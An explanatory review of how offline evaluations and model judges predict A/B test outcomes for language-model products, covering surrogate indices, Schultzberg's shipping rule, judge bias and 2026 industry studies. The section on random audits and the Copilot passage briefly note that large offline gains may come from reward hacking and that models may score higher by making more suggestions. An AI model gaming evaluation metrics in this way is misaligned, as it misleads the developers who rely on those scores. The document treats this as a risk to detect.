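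| Judge | Outcome verdict only | Share of good steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

Adding step labels to the outcome verdict helped all five judges. The percentages are consistent with 53 questions, which would mean the gains range from one question to eight. The comparison also slightly favors step labels, because taking the first attempt that passes ignores the judge's confidence in each attempt. A majority vote, which needs no judge, was right on 49.1% of questions, and at least one of the eight attempts was right on 77.4%.

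The benefit also depends on how the judge treats the steps after a mistake. When DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning judged each step independently, without propagating errors to later steps, its result with both signals fell from 64.2% to 50.9%, below the result from its outcome verdict alone. Gemini's result fell from 58.5% to 52.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning improved from 49.1% to 52.8%, perhaps because it was worse at working out which later steps depended on a mistake.

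## Offline tests as predictors of what users do

Developers often use judges like these to decide whether a new version of a product is ready for users. The final outcome is what users do with it over the following weeks or months. Economists who study schools and job training wait even longer for results, and technology companies have adopted one of their methods for predicting late outcomes from early ones.

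### Several early outcomes in one index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several short-term outcomes (S) into one prediction of a long-term outcome (Y). The method needs two datasets. One comes from an experiment and records each person's treatment and S, but not Y. The other covers people outside the experiment and records both S and Y, but need not record who got the treatment. Both include X, each person's characteristics before treatment.

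The surrogate index is the average final outcome of people with given short-term outcomes and characteristics:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Researchers use the second dataset to estimate how short-term outcomes predict the long-term one, compute that prediction for everyone in the experiment, and subtract the control group's average from the treated group's. Suppose smaller classes raise math scores by 2 points and reading scores by 1. If each math point is associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher graduation rate, and each reading point with a 1.5 percentage point higher rate, the estimated effect on graduation is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 2.5 percentage points.

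The estimate is right under three assumptions. The treated and control groups must not differ systematically before treatment, which randomization ensures. The short-term outcomes must together meet Prentice's fourth criterion, which means that Y does not depend on treatment among people with the same S and X. People with the same S and X must also have the same average Y in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Nobody can check the Prentice criterion from these two datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and Y.

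Athey and colleagues therefore tested the method on a finished experiment. In the 1980s, California randomly assigned welfare recipients to GAIN, a program that helped them find work, and researchers followed them for nine years. In Riverside County, the program raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over those nine years. The team set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict them from the first few quarters of data, using an index built from 13,725 people in three other counties.

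| Quarters of data used | Effect on employment so far | Effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The program's effect faded, so the early effect on employment was nearly twice the long-term effect. After a year and a half, the index came close to the long-term effect. Its standard errors were also smaller than those of the full nine-year comparison, by 35% according to the abstract and by at least 40% according to the tables.

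The team then restored the hidden data and tested the assumptions. Among people with the same employment record in the first quarter, treatment still changed long-term employment by 5.2 points, so one quarter of data was not enough to capture its effect. With six quarters, the difference fell to 0.4 points. The comparability assumption still failed, because Riverside residents had long-term employment about 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same early record. The estimated treatment effect remained accurate because this error affected the treated and control groups equally and cancelled out when their outcomes were subtracted.

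Someone analyzing the program in 1990 would not have known whether to stop after three or six quarters. Athey and colleagues propose a library of indices that researchers have checked against finished studies, so that researchers evaluating a new job-training program could use an index that worked for earlier ones.

### Two weeks of Netflix data against two months

An index can fail for a subscription service if customers differ in ways the data don't capture. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that makes loyal subscribers watch much more and those close to canceling watch slightly less. Average viewing rises, but more people cancel.

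*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checks how often an index leads to the wrong decision in Netflix's A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the current product or a new version. For 1,098 new versions of Netflix's personalization algorithms, the paper uses the first 14 days of a metric to predict its average over 63 days. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) uses the term "autosurrogate" for a surrogate that is an early reading of the metric it predicts.

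The index and the full 63 days led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but a rule that always predicted "no significant effect" at 63 days would have been right about 79% of the time. The launch decisions are more informative. Of the versions that the index would have launched, 79% were also significant improvements at 63 days. The index found 65% of all such improvements and never favored a version that was significantly harmful at 63 days.

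Finding only 65% of the improvements may be a good trade, because a company needs about 50% more tests to find the same number and can run up to four times as many if each lasts two weeks. The comparison was a fairly easy test of the index, though, because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days and real users had already tried each version.

### Four kinds of evidence for an offline test

An offline test runs the old and new versions of a product on saved tasks and compares their scores, without involving users. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) examines when a company can release a change to a language-model product using offline tests instead of an A/B test. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, distinguishes four levels at which a test can be valid.

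| Level | What is compared | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Single answers | A judge agrees with people |
| Cross-system | Different models or products | A benchmark ranks them as people do |
| Unit | Users within one trial | Both outcomes for each user |
| Trial | Changes to a product | Offline and online effects of many past changes |

The studies of model judges in the last section mostly provide output-level evidence, while *CodeReviewBench* (2026) provides cross-system evidence about code-review tools. It compares the tools' scores on 50 expert-labeled code changes with how developers responded to their comments on more than 500,000 real code changes. The two rankings of the tools agreed fairly well on precision, the share of a tool's comments that were worthwhile (a rank correlation of 0.69), but not at all on F1, which also counts the problems a tool missed (−0.05).

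Releasing a change requires trial-level evidence, and Schultzberg proves that unit-level evidence can't replace it. Suppose two changes each raise the surrogate by a point, but each point gained helps users under the first change and hurts them under the second. Within each change, the surrogate accounts for the whole effect. If half of all changes are of each kind, a change that raises the surrogate still has a 50% chance of harming users.

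### Noise in the record of past changes

Schultzberg's running example is a customer-support agent. The offline test measures how often a judge finds that the agent's reply correctly resolves the request. The final outcome is how often the customer neither needs a human nor makes contact again within seven days. The company has logged 200 past changes, each with its effects in the offline test and in an A/B test.

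The log contains estimates, not true effects. The true offline effects have a variance of 4 across changes (in squared percentage points), and measurement error adds 1, so 80% of the variance in the log is real. The true online effects have a variance of 0.09 and the error adds another 0.09, so only half is real. If the errors are independent, they inflate both variances but leave the covariance alone. A true R² of 0.6 therefore appears in the log as

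0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24

A team that saw an R² of 0.24 might abandon a useful test. But the team knows the error variances, so it can subtract them from the observed variances (5 − 1 = 4 and 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09) and recover an R² of about 0.6.

The correction can also overstate how well an offline test predicts A/B results. Many companies run A/B tests only on changes that did well offline, so their logs cover a narrower range of offline effects. Subtracting the usual error variance may then remove more variation than the log contains. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the corrected R² is 1 when the true value is 0.6. Teams can adjust for this if they know the screening rule. The corrected R² can also be too high if the judge scores the same conversations that the A/B test measures, because the errors are then correlated. With an error correlation of 0.3, a true R² of 0.6 appears as 0.86.

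### When to ship, test or kill a change

Suppose the support team measures an offline gain of x points for a new change. If true effects follow a normal distribution, the best prediction of the online effect is

0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

Here 0.05 and 0.5 are the average online and offline effects of past changes. The slope is the covariance of the true online and offline effects (0.465) divided by the variance of the offline effects, including error (5). The true online effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22 points.

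The team ships a change if the probability that it helps users is at least 90%, and drops it if that probability is at most 10%. It runs A/B tests only on the changes in between.

| Measured offline gain | Predicted online effect | Probability of no benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 points | +0.38 points | 4% | Ship |
| +2.94 | +0.28 | 10% | Ship (threshold) |
| +2 | +0.19 | 19% | A/B test |
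| −3.02 | −0.28 | 90% | Kill (threshold) |

With this rule, the team ships 14% of changes and kills 6% without an A/B test. The other 80% still need one, even though an R² of 0.6 is respectable. At an R² of 0.9, the rule would settle 43% of changes, and at 0.3 only 3%. The 10% risk applies to a change right at the threshold. Of all the changes the team ships, about 5% bring no benefit, compared with 43% if it shipped everything.

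These figures assume that the team knows the true averages, variances and covariance, but a team with only 200 past changes has to estimate them. In simulations with a 5% risk limit, 13% of logs with 200 past changes led to a rule under which more than 5% of shipped changes failed. The share of such logs was 20% with 100 past changes and 6% with 400.

The past changes also have to be of the same kind as the new one, which Schultzberg calls the strongest assumption in the paper. A record of prompt edits, for example, may be little help in predicting what happens when the team replaces the model.

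### A judge that is harder on the new version

More tasks reduce random error in an offline test, but not the error from a judge that treats the two versions differently. Suppose 63% of the old version's answers and 65% of the new version's are good. The judge passes 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, except in the last row, where it passes only 87% of the new version's good answers.

| | Old version | New version | Gain |
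|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are good | 63.00% | 65.00% | +2.00 points |
| Pass rate, same judge accuracy for both | 58.55% | 60.25% | +1.70 |
| Pass rate, judge 3 points less sensitive to the new version | 58.55% | 58.30% | −0.25 |

A judge that is equally inaccurate on both versions shrinks every effect by 15%, which is harmless as long as it does so for every change. The error that differs between versions makes a real improvement look like a loss, and a larger test would only make the wrong result look more certain. One known cause of such error is that language models tend to favor their own writing, so replacing the product's model can change how the judge scores it. Length may also matter for agents, because the web-agent judges that recognized far fewer successes on long runs than on short ones would penalize any change that makes an agent work longer.

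Schultzberg's remedy is to have people label answers from both versions and estimate the judge's accuracy on each. This is a lot of work, because reliably detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% to 87% would take about 1,800 labeled good answers from each version.

### Headlines that explain and headlines that get clicks

Schultzberg tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a media site that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. After exclusions, 183 headline changes remained, each from a separate test. GPT-4o-mini rated every headline five times, on a scale from 0 to 100, for how clearly it told readers what they would get. The final outcome was how often readers clicked.

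Both measurements were fairly precise, yet the corrected R² was only 0.023. At 10% risk, a headline would have had to gain 134 points to ship without an A/B test, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Under this rule, all 183 changes therefore had to be tested.

Offline tests might still predict clicks, because the judge in this example rated informativeness, and a headline can attract clicks by withholding information. Schultzberg chose this mismatch to show that the rule falls back on A/B tests when the offline score is uninformative. No changes shipped under the rule, so the example doesn't test whether such changes are safe.

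### Why unlike changes don't belong in one log

Combining prompt edits, model replacements and new tools in one log can create a relationship between offline test results and user behavior that doesn't exist within any one type of change. Teams may combine them anyway because each team makes so few changes.

Suppose prompt edits lower both the offline score and the online outcome by 3 points on average, while model replacements raise both by 3. Within each group, the two effects vary independently with a variance of 1, so the offline score predicts nothing. In a log with equal numbers of each, the covariance is 9 and both variances are 10, which gives

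R² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

The 0.81 reflects only the difference between model replacements and prompt edits, so the score would not help a team choose between two prompt edits. *OSWorld 2.0* had a milder version of this problem. Its partial scores predicted completion well across all nine configurations but poorly among the best five.

In a more realistic simulation, Schultzberg combined two groups of changes, one with an R² of 0.72 and one with an R² of 0.02, into a log with an R² of 0.27. A rule based on this log, with a 5% risk limit, shipped about a tenth of the changes in the weaker group, and 10.6% of the shipped changes brought no benefit. A rule based on the weaker group alone would have sent all of its changes to A/B tests.

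Teams should therefore define the kinds of change before looking at the data. This may not be enough, because changes of the same kind can still differ in how their offline results relate to what users do. In a simulation where an unlabelled fifth of the changes followed a weaker relationship, the estimated R² was nearly right, but 26% of shipped changes failed to help, against a limit of 10%.

### Random audits

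A team that uses the rule stops collecting the data that could show the rule is wrong. The support team would run A/B tests only on changes with offline gains between −3.02 and 2.94 points, so it would never learn how the changes with the largest offline gains affected users. Those gains are also the most likely to come from reward hacking.

Schultzberg simulated this failure. From the seventh period on, each point of true offline gain beyond 2 points lowered the expected online effect by 0.08 points. The simulated team kept shipping about 19 of 150 changes per period, and 31% of the shipped changes brought no benefit, three times the limit. Close monitoring of the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs.

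The remedy is to A/B test a random sample of the changes that the rule would ship anyway. When the team audited 40% of them, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after the problem began. The company can audit a change without delaying its release by keeping a small random share of users on the old version. The selection must be random because a team that audited only the changes it found suspicious could not estimate how often the others fail.

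### Users who bring harder tasks to a better agent

Even a perfect offline test may disagree with an A/B test, because users change what they ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which an old model and a new model each help 100 users write emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine emails. For difficult emails, the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 70%.

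The new model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, which encourages users to try something harder. In the second round, the old model gets 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, and the new model gets 10 routine and 80 difficult. The old model's success rate is (72 + 3) / 90 = 83%, and the new model's is (9 + 56) / 90 = 72%. An A/B test of success rates would therefore favor the old model, even though the new one would do better in an offline test that gave both models the same emails.

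In this case the offline test is right, and the online success rate is itself a bad surrogate for how much the model helps. Li shows that the two methods must agree if the offline difference between the models is large enough compared with the shift in requests and the variation in the new model's performance across requests. Agent developers have particular reason to record task difficulty, because people are likely to give longer jobs to an agent that has done well on short ones.

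One could also simulate users with a language model. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), show that this can give the right treatment effect under conditions much like those of the surrogate index. Learning how the simulated responses relate to human ones still requires data from real people.

### What a log of agent changes would cost

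To apply Schultzberg's rule to an agent, a developer would need one or two hundred past changes of the same kind, each with its offline effect, its effect on users in a randomized experiment, and a standard error for both. These should include some changes that did badly offline, so the developer would have to give some users versions it expects to be worse.

Long tasks make every part of this harder. At a 20% success rate, measuring the offline difference between two versions with a standard error of 1 percentage point takes about 3,200 independent runs of each. The strongest configuration in *OSWorld 2.0* costs $72 per task, and at that price testing a single change would cost about $460,000. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce the cost. Using checkpoint scores might also reduce it, and the developer could validate those scores against online results in the same way. But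 by the time the log is large enough, the developer may have replaced the model several times, and the old changes may no longer resemble the new ones.

### Three attempts in 2026

Three studies from 2026 compared offline and online effects across many versions of a language-model product. None involves tasks that last for hours, and all three companies still run A/B tests before a full release.

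*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the bank Nubank that tracks card deliveries and orders replacement cards. Across about ten versions of the agent, those with fewer failures in offline tests had more satisfied customers. The two best versions cut the offline failure rate by 20 to 25 percentage points and raised the satisfaction score by 37. But Nubank had used the same offline tests to screen out weak versions, and it compared every version with an original that could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a human. Later versions also kept adding features, and one switched to a new model. The correlation may therefore mostly show that a much more capable agent does better on both measures. A team choosing between two similar versions would need to know whether small improvements in offline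 tests predict small improvements in customer satisfaction.

GitHub Copilot's developers looked for that finer relationship but couldn't establish it. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares five offline tests with 20 A/B experiments on a model that suggests code edits as a programmer types. The developers analyzed the project's two phases separately, which partly avoids the pooling problem. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant correlations, and some correlations changed sign between phases. Higher scores on one test were associated with more dismissed suggestions (rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.60), perhaps because models could score higher by making more suggestions.

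Each phase had at most ten experiments, too few to distinguish a useless test from a fairly good one. Tests that examine only the model also miss the effects of changes to the editor. In another experiment, the developers kept the model the same but stopped the editor from repeating suggestions that users had ignored, and dismissals fell by 22%.

Meta has the strongest evidence so far. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied a conversational assistant that can use tools. They trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return within six hours and applied it to the responses of each version of the assistant in 4,832 saved conversations. They used past experiments to convert the scores into predicted effects on engagement over seven days. They then froze the method and compared its predictions with the results of eight later experiments,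 which contained 113 comparisons between a new version and a control.

The frozen method had an F1 of 81% at identifying significant gains and losses, and it never predicted a significant effect in the wrong direction. The classifier's raw scores had an F1 of 34% and gave the wrong direction 31 times, so most of the accuracy came from learning how past scores related to past results. Agreement was weaker when both versions used models of similar capability, as is usual when a team adjusts a prompt. The 113 comparisons are also not independent, because several versions in an experiment can share a control. Engagement may also be a poor final outcome for an agent, since a user whose task failed might come back within six hours to try again. Meta uses the predictions to decide which versions to A/B test first, so a wrong prediction can delay a version's test.
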